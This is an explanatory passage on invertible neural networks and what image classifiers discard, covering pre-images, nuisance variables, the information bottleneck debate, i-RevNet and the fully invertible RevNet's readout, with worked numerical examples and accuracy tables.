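# Using invertible neural networks to see what a classifier discards

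## What a classifier discards, and two meanings of "nuisance"

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings are learned from labelled examples. The class contains far less information than the picture. The colour of the fire engine, the street behind it and the angle of the light may all be lost, and the class alone doesn't show where or how. An invertible neural network offers an unusually direct way to find out. Every step except the last can be run backwards, so the network loses no information before then.

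### From pixels to class scores

Image classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green and blue) for each pixel, so the input is 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 numbers. The standard version of ImageNet, a photograph collection that researchers have long used to compare classifiers, has 1,000 classes, so a network for it outputs 1,000 numbers.

The layers sit between the network's input and its output. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The best known is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many image networks also use pooling, which replaces a small block of neighbouring values with their maximum or average. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given image.

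The final 1,000 numbers are the logits, or class scores, which can have any size and sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so class k gets p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j). With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decision is the class with the highest logit, called the "argmax".

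Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average cross-entropy over the training images. Cross-entropy is a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. In the three-class example, it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The penalty depends on an image only through its logits and its label, so it neither rewards nor penalises keeping information about the street behind the fire engine.

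A classifier must give many images the same scores. At eight bits per colour value there are 2^1,204,224 possible images, while 1,000 logits at 32 bits each allow at most 2^32,000 lists of scores. On average, at least 2^1,172,224 images share each list. Nearly all of them are meaningless speckle, so we can learn little from the count alone about which recognisable pictures a classifier treats alike.

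### Pre-images, and why they are hard to describe

The pre-image of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) distinguishes three pre-images, according to the point in the network at which one compares other images with a reference image x:

- The layer pre-image contains every image with the same activations as x at a chosen layer.
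- The logit pre-image contains every image with the same logits as x.
- The argmax pre-image contains every image that gets the same decision as x.

Each set contains the one before: layer ⊆ logit ⊆ argmax. If two images agree at a layer, all the later arithmetic starts from identical numbers, so their logits agree too, and equal logits have the same maximum. The reverse fails. Logits of (3, 1) and (5, 2) both favour the first class, but they are different logits. (Some networks have skip connections, which carry earlier values around a layer. There the comparison has to include whatever takes the detour.)

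Describing what these sets contain is harder, because even a single ReLU unit can have a pre-image that is a line segment for one output and an area for another. Suppose a unit reads two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). If h = 0.5, then x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, and the pre-image is the line segment from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.5). If h = 0, we know only that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so the pre-image is a triangle that covers half of all possible inputs, including (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.7).

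*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) works this out for a whole layer. Each active unit contributes an equation and each inactive unit an inequality. Depending on the image, the solutions form a single point, a bounded solid with flat faces, or, if pixel values have no limits, an unbounded region. The researchers tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, using a network with 3,500 units in its first layer. When an image activated at least 784 units, there were enough equations to determine it uniquely. Between 723 and 784 active units, the solutions were bounded for some images and unbounded for others.

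The results are starker with fewer units. In a network with only 100 ReLU units in the first layer, Behrmann and colleagues changed a picture of a "3" into a "6", and also into a "4", without changing any of the 100 activations. Because the activations were identical, no later layer could have told the three pictures apart, however well it was trained.

Max pooling also splits the pre-image into separate pieces. If the maximum of four values is 0.9, any one of the four may be the 0.9, with the other three anywhere at or below it, so the pre-image has four pieces. Two such blocks give sixteen pieces, and a 112 by 112 grid of values, pooled two by two, has 3,136 blocks and gives 4^3136 pieces. Tracing the pieces back through an earlier layer bends and splits each one further.

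So describing a pre-image exactly soon becomes impractical. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that deciding whether even one ReLU layer always maps different inputs to different outputs is coNP-complete, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. For whole networks, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) notes that exact computation may need exponentially many splits. Work on safety guarantees, such as *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), therefore uses simpler shapes that lie inside the true pre-image or enclose it. These hardness results describe the worst case for the complete pre-image, and finding one more input in it can be much easier.

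### Two meanings of "nuisance"

Some of what a classifier discards is irrelevant to its task. For example, the brightness of a photograph of a fire engine doesn't affect its class, so a classifier should treat bright and dim versions alike. Researchers call such variation a nuisance, but they also use the word for something else, and the two meanings are easy to confuse.

In the first sense, a nuisance is defined by the correct label. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* introduces an "oracle", an ideal judge of the correct label, and a person usually fills this role. A task nuisance is a change to an image that doesn't change the oracle's label. This definition doesn't refer to any network.

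The other sense of "nuisance" refers to the network alone. A classifier's last step, its readout, gets the class scores, or logits, from the final representation. In some invertible classifiers, the readout uses 1,000 fixed coordinates of that representation as the logits and ignores the rest. The coordinates it uses are the logit variables, z_s (the paper calls them "semantic"), and the others are the nuisance variables, z_n. "Nuisance" here means only that the readout ignores these variables. They might hold lighting and background, but they might equally hold the shape of the object.

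The same paper uses a toy problem in which both cases are easy to see. The inputs are points on two spheres with the same centre, and the task is to say which sphere a point lies on. Let the spheres have radii 1 and 1.3 in a space of 500 dimensions. A classifier that adds up the squares of all 500 coordinates finds the radius and ignores the direction. Rotating a point about the centre changes its direction but not its correct label, so the variation this classifier ignores is exactly the task nuisance.

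A classifier that adds up only the first 499 squares and answers "outer" when the total exceeds 1 makes practically no errors on randomly drawn points, since one coordinate in 500 rarely contributes much. But if a point on the inner sphere has a last coordinate of 0, raising that coordinate to 0.83 increases the squared distance from the centre from 1 to 1.69, which is 1.3². The point now lies on the outer sphere, but the classifier still answers "inner". The last coordinate is a nuisance variable for this classifier even though it can determine the correct answer, and an accuracy test on random points would almost certainly miss the fault.

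The same fault occurs with images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives an example in which changing 20 pixels turns an MNIST "3" into a "5" for a human reader, but overly invariant models still classify it as a "3". A classifier can also have the opposite fault, where its scores change in response to something irrelevant, such as a faint pattern of noise.

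### Mutual information and the bottleneck view

Researchers use mutual information to measure how much a network has discarded, rather than which images it confuses. The mutual information I(a;b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, usually measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

In a simple example, four pictures are equally common: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The task is to name the shape. Before looking, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the picture and 1 bit about the label. Seeing the picture settles the label, so I(picture; label) = 1 bit. Learning only the colour does not help, so I(colour; label) = 0. If nine in ten circles were red and nine in ten squares were blue, the colour would allow a good guess, and I(colour; label) would rise to about 0.53 bits.

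That lopsided collection complicates the first meaning of nuisance. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance statistically, as anything that affects the input and has zero mutual information with the label. By that definition, colour is a nuisance in the balanced collection but not in the lopsided one. Yet repainting a circle never makes it a square, so by the oracle's standard a change of colour is a task nuisance in both. Training on the lopsided collection can still push a classifier to use colour, because colour there carries information about the label.

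Achille and Soatto also show why discarding information the label does not need might be useful: it limits how much a representation can hold about nuisances. Suppose a representation z keeps all the information the input x contains about the label y. They prove that I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y) for any nuisance n that affects z only through x. In the balanced collection, a full copy of the picture has I(z;x) = 2 bits, so it can hold at most 2 − 1 = 1 bit about colour. A representation of shape alone has I(z;x) = 1 bit, so it can hold none.

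*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) turns this into an account of deep learning. It proposes that a good network should minimise I(X; X̂) − β I(X̂; Y), where X is the input, X̂ the network's internal representation, Y the label, and β the weight on prediction relative to compression. Each layer sees only the previous layer's output, so later layers cannot recover information about the label that an earlier one loses. Ideally, each layer drops some irrelevant detail and passes on the rest. Tishby and Zaslavsky conclude that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", where generalisation means good performance on images outside the training set.

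The argument's weakness is that it relies on an upper limit for the error, and that limit rises as the representation gets more complex. The actual error can be well below the limit, so a network could keep every detail and still do well. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, called it "widely believed" that networks succeed by progressively discarding uninformative detail, and tested this idea by building a classifier that keeps everything until its final step.

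Measurements on ordinary networks have not supported the strong claim. Early experiments reported a fitting phase in training, followed by a compression phase in which information about the input falls. Later experiments gave conflicting results, partly because this information is hard to measure. For a deterministic network with continuous inputs, the true mutual information is infinite. *Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks* (2021) lowered the numerical precision until the mutual information could be calculated exactly, and found no compression in hidden ReLU layers. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) restricted activations further, to 0 or 1. Even then, 10,000 test images are enough for this calculation only in layers of about ten units. Across 375 small networks they often saw compression, with the information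 mostly falling by a quarter or more from its peak, but compression did not consistently go with better accuracy on held-out images.

Ordinary networks don't necessarily keep the detail in their inputs. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of each layer's input a linear model could reconstruct from that layer's output in nine ImageNet networks. In seven of them, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last, excluding layers that process only one position at a time. How much a layer compresses its input predicted the loss more consistently than depth did. Some of the loss therefore comes from the network's design, though training may add to it.

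### Present, used and showable

"Discarded" can mean that information is gone, or that it is still there but has no effect. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026), an audit of a drone-video benchmark, defines terms that separate these two meanings. A representation encodes a variable M if the mutual information between them is above zero. A classifier uses M if deliberately changing M changes its predictions. In the paper's example, the representation has two independent coordinates, M and Z, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. M can be recovered perfectly from the representation, but changing it never changes the output. If Z also depended on M, changing M could change the output even though the classifier ignores the first coordinate.

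*Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several sciences think about representation, points out that information can be present in a format that later stages cannot access. Researchers often test for accessible information with a probe, a separate model trained to predict some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there in a form the probe can read, but not whether the classifier relies on it. To test this, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

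Real classifiers fall between full use and none. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) edited the background texture of photographs and traced the effect to the scores. Background information survived in groups of units throughout the layers studied. In 248 of 444 pet photographs, the units with positive readout weights and those with negative weights pushed the score in opposite directions and partly cancelled, even though the individual contributions taken together reinforced one another. The background information was therefore still present at the end, but most of its influence on the score may have cancelled.

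Whether anyone can show the information as a picture is another question. A probe might recover the time of day from a representation, but that label doesn't show what else in the scene survived. For an ordinary network, turning activations back into pixels requires an extra method to fill in whatever the layers have lost. Spiridonov and colleagues note that the resulting picture mixes what the network kept with the method's own assumptions about what natural images look like, so a crisp street behind the fire engine could come from either. An invertible network needs no such filling in, because its own weights determine the one image that belongs to each final representation.

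## Invertible classifiers: losing nothing until the last step

We can undo a whole network if we can undo each of its layers, starting from the last. Ordinary layers such as ReLUs and max pooling rarely allow this, and even when a layer has an inverse, it may be slow to compute. Many invertible networks therefore use coupling layers, which Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014) developed in *NICE* for a model that learns how probable different images are. Jacobsen and colleagues note that this design resembles the Feistel ciphers of cryptography, which also scramble data in steps that are easy to reverse.

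### The coupling layer

A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂. It copies x₁ and adds some function m of x₁ to x₂:

y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁)

The inverse is a subtraction. Since x₁ is still there, we can compute m(x₁) again and take it away:

x₁ = y₁
x₂ = y₂ − m(y₁)

Suppose each part is a single number and m squares its input, so y₂ = x₂ + x₁². The input (1, 2) gives y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 2 + 1² = 3. To go backwards from (1, 3), we read off x₁ = 1, square it again, and subtract the result from 3 to get x₂ = 2.

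Squaring has no inverse, because 1 and −1 have the same square, but the backward pass only repeats the squaring and never has to undo it. The inputs (1, 2) and (−1, 2) give (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which still differ in the copied number. The function m can therefore be any function with the right number of outputs, including a deep ReLU network. For MNIST digits, Dinh and his co-authors used ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

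A coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the two halves. It takes at least three layers before every number can influence every other, and NICE generally used four. The first layer changes x₂ using x₁, and the second changes x₁ using the new x₂. A number in x₂ can't affect the other numbers in x₂ until the third layer.

Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, built their model from a more flexible version, affine coupling, which multiplies as well as adds:

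y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)
x₂ = (y₂ − t(x₁)) · exp(−s(x₁))

Again, s and t can be arbitrary networks. The exponential is always positive, so the layer never multiplies by zero, which would be impossible to undo. If s(1) = ln 2 and t(1) = 1, the input (1, 2) gives y₂ = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, and the inverse gives (5 − 1) / 2 = 2.

An additive coupling layer preserves volume. In the two-number example, a region of inputs becomes a region of outputs with a different shape but the same area. Affine coupling can change the area, which matters for modelling probabilities. *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (Draxler, Wahl and colleagues, 2024) proves that volume-preserving networks cannot approximate every probability distribution, while affine coupling layers can get arbitrarily close to any distribution in a broad class.

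For classification, the extra freedom seems to matter less. In *Invertible Residual Networks*, Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) converted Glow, an image generator made of coupling layers, into a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The affine version misclassified 12.63% of test images and the additive version 12.36%. The two versions also mixed their channels differently, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives no sign that additive coupling hurts accuracy.

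### Shrinking the grid without dropping pixels

Image classifiers usually reduce the resolution so that later layers can cover more of the image at once and need less computation. They do this by pooling or by striding, which means computing outputs only at every second position. Both methods normally lose information.

Real NVP has a lossless alternative called squeezing. It cuts the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and stacks the four values of each block at one position, as separate channels (layers of the image, such as its red values). For example, a block holding 5, 7, 1 and 3 in a single-channel image becomes one position with those values as its four channels. This halves the height and width and quadruples the number of channels. Putting the values back in their original places undoes the step. Squeezing is still in use, for example in *Multi-Scale Invertible Neural Network for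 Wide-Range Variable-Rate Learned Image Compression* (2025).

Repeated squeezing reshapes a standard ImageNet picture from 224 × 224 × 3 to 112 × 112 × 12, then 56 × 56 × 48, 28 × 28 × 192, 14 × 14 × 768 and finally 7 × 7 × 3,072. Each shape contains 150,528 numbers.

### From RevNet to i-RevNet

Coupling layers reached image classification for a practical reason. To train a network, one has to work out how each weight affects the penalty, and the usual algorithm needs the activations of every layer. Storing them takes a lot of memory. Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, avoided most of the storage by recomputing each layer's activations from those of the next layer. Their network, RevNet, is a variant of the ResNet, a standard design in which each block adds its result to its input. A RevNet block updates both halves in turn:

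y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)
y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

and its inverse is x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁), followed by x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂). The recomputation adds about a third to the arithmetic of training, and closer to half on the hardware that Gomez and colleagues used. Accuracy barely changed. On ImageNet, a 104-layer RevNet had a top-1 error of 23.10%, against 23.01% for a ResNet of similar size. (The top-1 error is the share of images for which the class with the highest score is wrong.)

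RevNet kept a handful of ordinary layers for pooling and striding. These cost little memory, so for Gomez and colleagues they were no problem, but they mean that nobody can run the network backwards all the way to the pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced them with squeezing and called the result i-RevNet. If a and b are the two halves before a block, and a′ and b′ the halves after it, the block computes

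a′ = S(b)
b′ = a + F(b)

and the inverse is

b = S⁻¹(a′)
a = b′ − F(b)

F is a small network of three convolutions (layers that apply the same weights at every position), each preceded by a normalisation step and a ReLU. S is the squeezing step at a few depths and leaves its input unchanged elsewhere. If S leaves its input unchanged and F squares its input, the halves a = 2 and b = 1 become a′ = 1 and b′ = 3. This is the two-number example with its halves swapped.

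Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet. The bijective version has 150,528 numbers at every layer, as many as the image, and images and final representations correspond one to one. The injective version first pads its input with zeros, which doubles the count to about 300,000. Different images still get different representations, but most lists of 300,000 numbers don't correspond to any image.

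| Network | Layers | Parameters | Top-1 error on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 50 | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | 56 | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, injective | 56 | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, bijective | 300 | 29 million | 26.7% |

So making the network invertible meant using more parameters or losing some accuracy. The injective i-RevNet matched the ResNet's accuracy but had about seven times as many parameters. The bijective one had about as many parameters as the ResNet but was two percentage points less accurate, despite having six times the layers. Jacobsen and colleagues did not search widely for good settings and expected that more engineering would narrow the gap. On CIFAR-10 there was hardly any gap. Behrmann and colleagues trained an i-RevNet that misclassified 5.6% of images, against 5.5% for a comparable ResNet.

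Later reversible networks have closed the accuracy gap on ImageNet too, but most were designed to save memory, and often only part of the network is reversible. *Reversible Vision Transformers* (Mangalam, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. The mid-sized reversible model and its ordinary counterpart both classified 81.8% of ImageNet images correctly, and the reversible one reduced the memory needed per training image from 129.7 to 17.0 megabytes. But the first step of the small reversible model turns the 768 pixel values of each patch into 384 numbers, so it loses information before the first reversible block.

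In *Reversible Column Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reached 90.0% on ImageNet after also training on a larger private collection. Their network connects several sub-networks reversibly, but they acknowledge that downsampling inside a sub-network can still discard information. Language models now use reversible connections too. *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a way to convert existing models, and *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports using reversible layers to save memory while training a model with 120 billion parameters. The older i-RevNet is still more useful for studying what a classifier discards, because it can be inverted all the way back to the image.

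### Classes separate although nothing is lost

To find out how i-RevNet can classify images while keeping all the information in them, Jacobsen and colleagues looked at how the arrangement of the images changes from layer to layer. They chose 100 ImageNet classes at random, with about 120,000 training images, and recorded the bijective network's activations after each block. They averaged each channel over all positions and trained two simple classifiers on the averages.

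The first was a linear classifier, which does well only if flat boundaries can separate the classes. The second was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the label of the closest training image. It does well only if images of the same class lie close together.

Both improved steadily with depth, and faster over the last three layers. At the end, the linear classifier did slightly better than the network's own output, which got 77% right on these 100 classes. The network had learned to distinguish 1,000 classes and had not been adjusted to the smaller task. An ordinary ResNet showed a similar gradual improvement, so networks separate images by class in much the same way whether or not they can discard anything.

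Some of the improvement may come from having more features, since classifiers tend to do better with more of them. Squeezing adds channels, so each image has only 48 averages after the first block but 3,072 near the end. Averaging over positions also discards the layout of the picture, so the test shows only how accessible the class is in the averages, which contain less information than the whole representation.

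In a second test, Jacobsen and colleagues measured how many dimensions the class information occupies in the final layer. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. They kept only the first d of these directions and retrained the two classifiers. Accuracy fell markedly only when d dropped below about 200, out of 3,072. A linear classifier for 100 classes never needs more than 100 directions, but it chooses them using the labels, which PCA doesn't use. The result therefore means that the class information lies in the directions where the representation varies most. The variation within classes must largely lie in other directions, or be small.

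### Contracting a direction without deleting it

Jacobsen and colleagues call this process contraction. If a coordinate is multiplied by 0.001, two images that differed by 1 in that coordinate now differ by 0.001, which hardly affects a nearest-neighbour classifier. Dividing by 0.001 restores the difference. Multiplying the coordinate by zero deletes the difference, and no later step can restore it.

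It may seem odd that additive coupling layers can contract anything, since all they do is add. But a few additions in a row can do it. Take two numbers, u and v, and apply four coupling steps:

1. Add u to v.
2. Add v to u.
3. Subtract half of u from v.
4. Subtract twice v from u.

Starting from (3, 8), these steps give (3, 11), (14, 11), (14, 4) and (6, 4). This doubles u and halves v, as it would from any starting point. After ten rounds, u has grown by a factor of 1,024 and v has shrunk by the same factor. Distances between points now depend almost entirely on u, but running the forty steps backwards still recovers v, apart from rounding errors. The inverse magnifies these errors in the directions that the network contracted.

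The doubling of u follows from the fact that i-RevNets conserve volume, so, as Behrmann and his co-authors note, they have to stretch some directions whenever they contract others. A classifier can use this to stretch the differences between classes and contract those within them.

This distinction also partly reconciles i-RevNet with the information bottleneck view, in which a network succeeds by compressing its input. In exact arithmetic, contraction doesn't change the mutual information between image and representation. But after ten rounds, the 8 in the example has shrunk to 0.008, so if we add random noise of about 0.01 to every coordinate, the noise hides it. A defender of the bottleneck view could say that i-RevNet compresses in this weaker sense. Its layers still keep the detail, though, since we can reconstruct the picture from them.

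### Images between images

Because the bijective i-RevNet has an image for every final representation, one can pick a point in the representation space that no photograph produced and see what it looks like. Jacobsen and colleagues took pairs of images, x⁰ and x¹, computed their final representations Φ(x⁰) and Φ(x¹), and moved from one to the other in a straight line:

φᵗ = t Φ(x⁰) + (1 − t) Φ(x¹), with t between 0 and 1.

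They then ran the network backwards from several points on the line. The pairs came from a face dataset, a texture dataset and ImageNet.

The resulting images differ from those we would get by fading one picture into the other. The two-number network shows why. The inputs (−1, 2) and (1, 2) have the outputs (−1, 3) and (1, 3). The midpoint of these outputs is (0, 3), which the inverse turns into the input (0, 3), but the midpoint of the two inputs is (0, 2).

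In some of the face sequences, the head appeared to turn as t changed, which suggests that the network had mapped a three-dimensional rotation to something close to a straight line. The intermediate images were noisy even when the two originals differed only a little, but most were still recognisable.

The inverse doesn't use a separate reconstruction method, so the noise can't come from one. The noise probably appears because photographs take up a small, curved part of the representation space, and a straight line between two of them soon leaves it. Training on photographs did not require the points in between to produce natural-looking images.

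### What the result refuted

The bijective i-RevNet keeps every detail of an image until its last layer, and it still classifies 73.3% of unseen ImageNet images correctly among 1,000 classes. Tishby and Zaslavsky's statement that compression is necessary for generalisation therefore can't be true of the hidden layers, at least if compression means losing information.

Some of the paper's reviewers for a 2018 conference questioned why this was surprising. According to a summary by Packt Hub, they pointed out that a network could simply output the image alongside an ordinary classifier's features, F(x) = {x, φ(x)}. Such a network is invertible and classifies as well as the ordinary one. This is a good objection to how much we learn from the result, but it doesn't make the result false. If anything, the reviewers' network is an even simpler counterexample.

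The objection also applies less to the bijective version than to the injective one. Each layer of the injective version has twice as many numbers as the image, so it has room for a complete copy and extra features. The bijective version does not have room for both, so it has to form its features by transforming the image itself. But its readout uses only 3,072 averages, and the other variation in the final layer could still resemble the original picture quite closely.

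Ordinary networks may still lose detail. Spiridonov and colleagues found that much of the input became unrecoverable by linear means, but they measured different networks, so i-RevNet has no bearing on their results. Behrmann and colleagues tested invertibility more directly. In a standard residual block, y = x + g(x), x can be recovered from y by repeatedly computing x ← y − g(x), provided that g always brings points closer together. If g(x) = x/2 and y = 3, the first four guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, and later guesses converge to 2.

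Behrmann and colleagues enforced this condition during training, which made their networks invertible. With the mildest limit they tried, the network was almost as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the same design without the condition (6.78% error against 6.69%). Without the condition, the procedure still recovered the images from a ResNet trained on MNIST digits, but it failed on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They conclude that a network can be invertible by chance, but that this is unlikely and hard to predict.

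i-RevNet's decision also doesn't depend on everything the network has kept. Its readout averages each of the 3,072 channels over the 7 by 7 grid, applies a ReLU, and combines the results into 1,000 logits. All of the information loss happens in these three operations, which reduce 150,528 numbers to 1,000. But the discarded information has no coordinates of its own. Most of the 150,528 numbers affect the logits slightly, through an average, so we can't just pick out the ones that the classifier ignores and change them.

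## The simplified readout: putting the discarded part in named coordinates

The averaging step in i-RevNet's readout is easy to handle, because we can change any of a channel's 49 numbers as long as their average stays the same. The ReLU that follows is harder because it sets negative averages to zero. An average of −1 can fall to −5 without affecting the scores, but an average of 1 can change only if other channels compensate. So which changes leave the scores the same depends on the image.

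Suppose there are only two channels, with averages a₁ and a₂, and one score, max(0, a₁) + max(0, a₂). The score is 2 everywhere on the line segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2). It is also 2 at every point directly below (2, 0), such as (2, −3), and directly to the left of (0, 2), so the points with this score form a line with two bends. In i-RevNet, each of 3,072 channels can be above or below zero, so the set of points with a given score can have up to 2^3072 flat pieces. This set contains everything the classifier discards, but it doesn't give us a fixed list of numbers to copy from one image to another.

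### A thousand numbers used, the rest ignored

Jacobsen and three other researchers removed this difficulty in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They dropped the final linear map and had the invertible network produce the logits itself, as part of its final representation. If F is the network and the image x consists of d numbers, then z = F(x) also consists of d numbers. With C classes, the simplified readout splits them into

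z_s = (z₁, …, z_C), the logit variables
z_n = (z_{C+1}, …, z_d), the nuisance variables

and the classifier is

D(x) = argmax over k = 1, …, C of softmax(z_s)_k.

In other words, the decision is the position of the largest of the first C numbers.

If there are two classes and z has four numbers, an image might have z = (2, 0.5, −1.3, 0.7). The first two numbers are the logits, which give probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18. We can replace −1.3 and 0.7 with any numbers and the probabilities stay the same. Each replacement corresponds to exactly one input, which we find by running the network backwards.

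A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, and ImageNet has C = 1,000. The readout therefore uses 1,000 coordinates and ignores the other 149,528, or 99.3% of the total. This percentage doesn't measure how much information the readout discards, because some coordinates can vary much more than others.

i-RevNet's own ending ignores just as many dimensions, at least for an image in which every channel's average is positive. Averaging removes 48 dimensions from each of 3,072 channels, or 147,456 in total. Going from 3,072 averages to 1,000 logits removes at least 2,072 more, and the sum is again 149,528. So the simplified readout doesn't reduce the amount of variation that the classifier ignores. It puts that variation in the same coordinates for every image.

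### Inside the fully invertible RevNet

The researchers called their network a fully invertible RevNet. For ImageNet, it begins with two squeezing steps. Four stages follow, each with four coupling blocks and another squeezing step. (That makes six halvings of the resolution, but 224 divides evenly by two only five times. Either the published description counts one too many or the network used images of another size.)

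The first three stages use additive coupling, and the last uses affine coupling, which multiplies as well as adds. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) built a later invertible ImageNet classifier from affine blocks. They had to limit the multiplier because the exponential in the formula could otherwise grow so large that training became unstable.

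The fully invertible RevNet also uses actnorm, a layer from Glow. Actnorm multiplies each channel by one learned number and adds another, which can be undone as long as the multiplier isn't zero. With a multiplier of 2 and an addition of 1, it turns 3 into 7, and the inverse is (7 − 1) / 2 = 3. Unlike the additive blocks, actnorm can change volume, because it can shrink or stretch a whole channel.

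The remaining problem is where to put the logits. They could be the first C numbers of the final representation, but each of those belongs to a particular position in the image. ResNets average over all positions before they classify, so an object's position matters less. Averaging loses information, so the simplified readout uses a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which computes the average and also keeps the rest of the information.

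The DCT rewrites a grid of numbers as a mixture of wave patterns, from completely flat to rapidly alternating. For a grid with 5 and 7 in the top row and 1 and 3 in the bottom row, it computes four numbers:

- half the sum of all four values: (5 + 7 + 1 + 3) / 2 = 8
- half the difference between the left and right columns: (6 − 10) / 2 = −2
- half the difference between the top and bottom rows: (12 − 4) / 2 = 4
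- half the difference between the two diagonals: (8 − 8) / 2 = 0

The 8 is twice the average, and the other three numbers describe how the values differ across the grid. These four numbers are enough to recover every original value. For example, (8 − 2 + 4 + 0) / 2 gives the 5 in the top left corner.

On a 7 by 7 grid, the DCT produces one number proportional to the average and 48 others. The fully invertible RevNet classifies using the low-frequency components, which are the flat or slowly varying patterns. If the final representation has 3,072 channels and each of the 1,000 logits is the average component of one channel, then z_n consists of the other 2,072 average components and the 147,456 remaining components.

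Reading classes only from the averages may reduce accuracy somewhat. Mackowiak and colleagues also used a DCT, but let their classifier use all the components. The averages had by far the most influence on its decisions, yet accuracy fell by several percentage points when they trained it without the other components. Their network had a different readout, so the drop could be smaller in the fully invertible RevNet.

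### The price in accuracy

The fully invertible RevNet is about as accurate on ImageNet as the weaker of the standard networks the researchers compared it with. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 30.43% | 10.80% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, 48 layers | 29.50% | 11.30% |
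| VGG19 | 28.70% | 9.90% |
| i-RevNet, bijective, 300 layers | 26.70% | not given |
| ResNet50 | 24.70% | 7.89% |

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* describes this as "roughly on par". That is fair for ResNet18 and VGG19, but ResNet50 is almost five percentage points better, and even ResNet18 has a lower top-5 error. The network is 2.8 points worse than the bijective i-RevNet, but we can't attribute that gap to the readout, because the i-RevNet has six times as many layers. On the much easier MNIST digits, the fully invertible RevNet misclassified 0.39% of test images, against 0.21% for the best published result at the time.

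Invertible classifiers can do better than this. Mackowiak and colleagues reached 76.27% accuracy on ImageNet, against 77.40% for a ResNet-50, when they combined each network's predictions for ten crops of every image. Their network needed about twice as much computation as the ResNet.

The best classifiers are now far ahead of all of these. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, and the best of them, EVA-02, agreed with the original ImageNet label on 91.33% of images. Its error of 8.67% is less than a third of the fully invertible RevNet's. The paper left out images that show none of the 1,000 classes, which makes the comparison slightly unequal. It also found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, which can make a gap of a point or two between networks hard to interpret, but not a gap of 20 points.

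EVA-02 was trained on many more images than the standard ImageNet dataset contains, so networks trained on ImageNet alone give a fairer comparison. *MAPS* (2026), which introduces a set of computer-generated test scenes, lists accuracies for such networks, including 84.06% for ConvNeXt-Base and 69.76% for ResNet-18, a design from the mid-2010s. The fully invertible RevNet, at 70.5%, is close to ResNet-18. A stronger classifier may well use some of the information that this RevNet ignores, so we shouldn't assume that newer classifiers typically ignore the same things.

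### The same split with a linear readout

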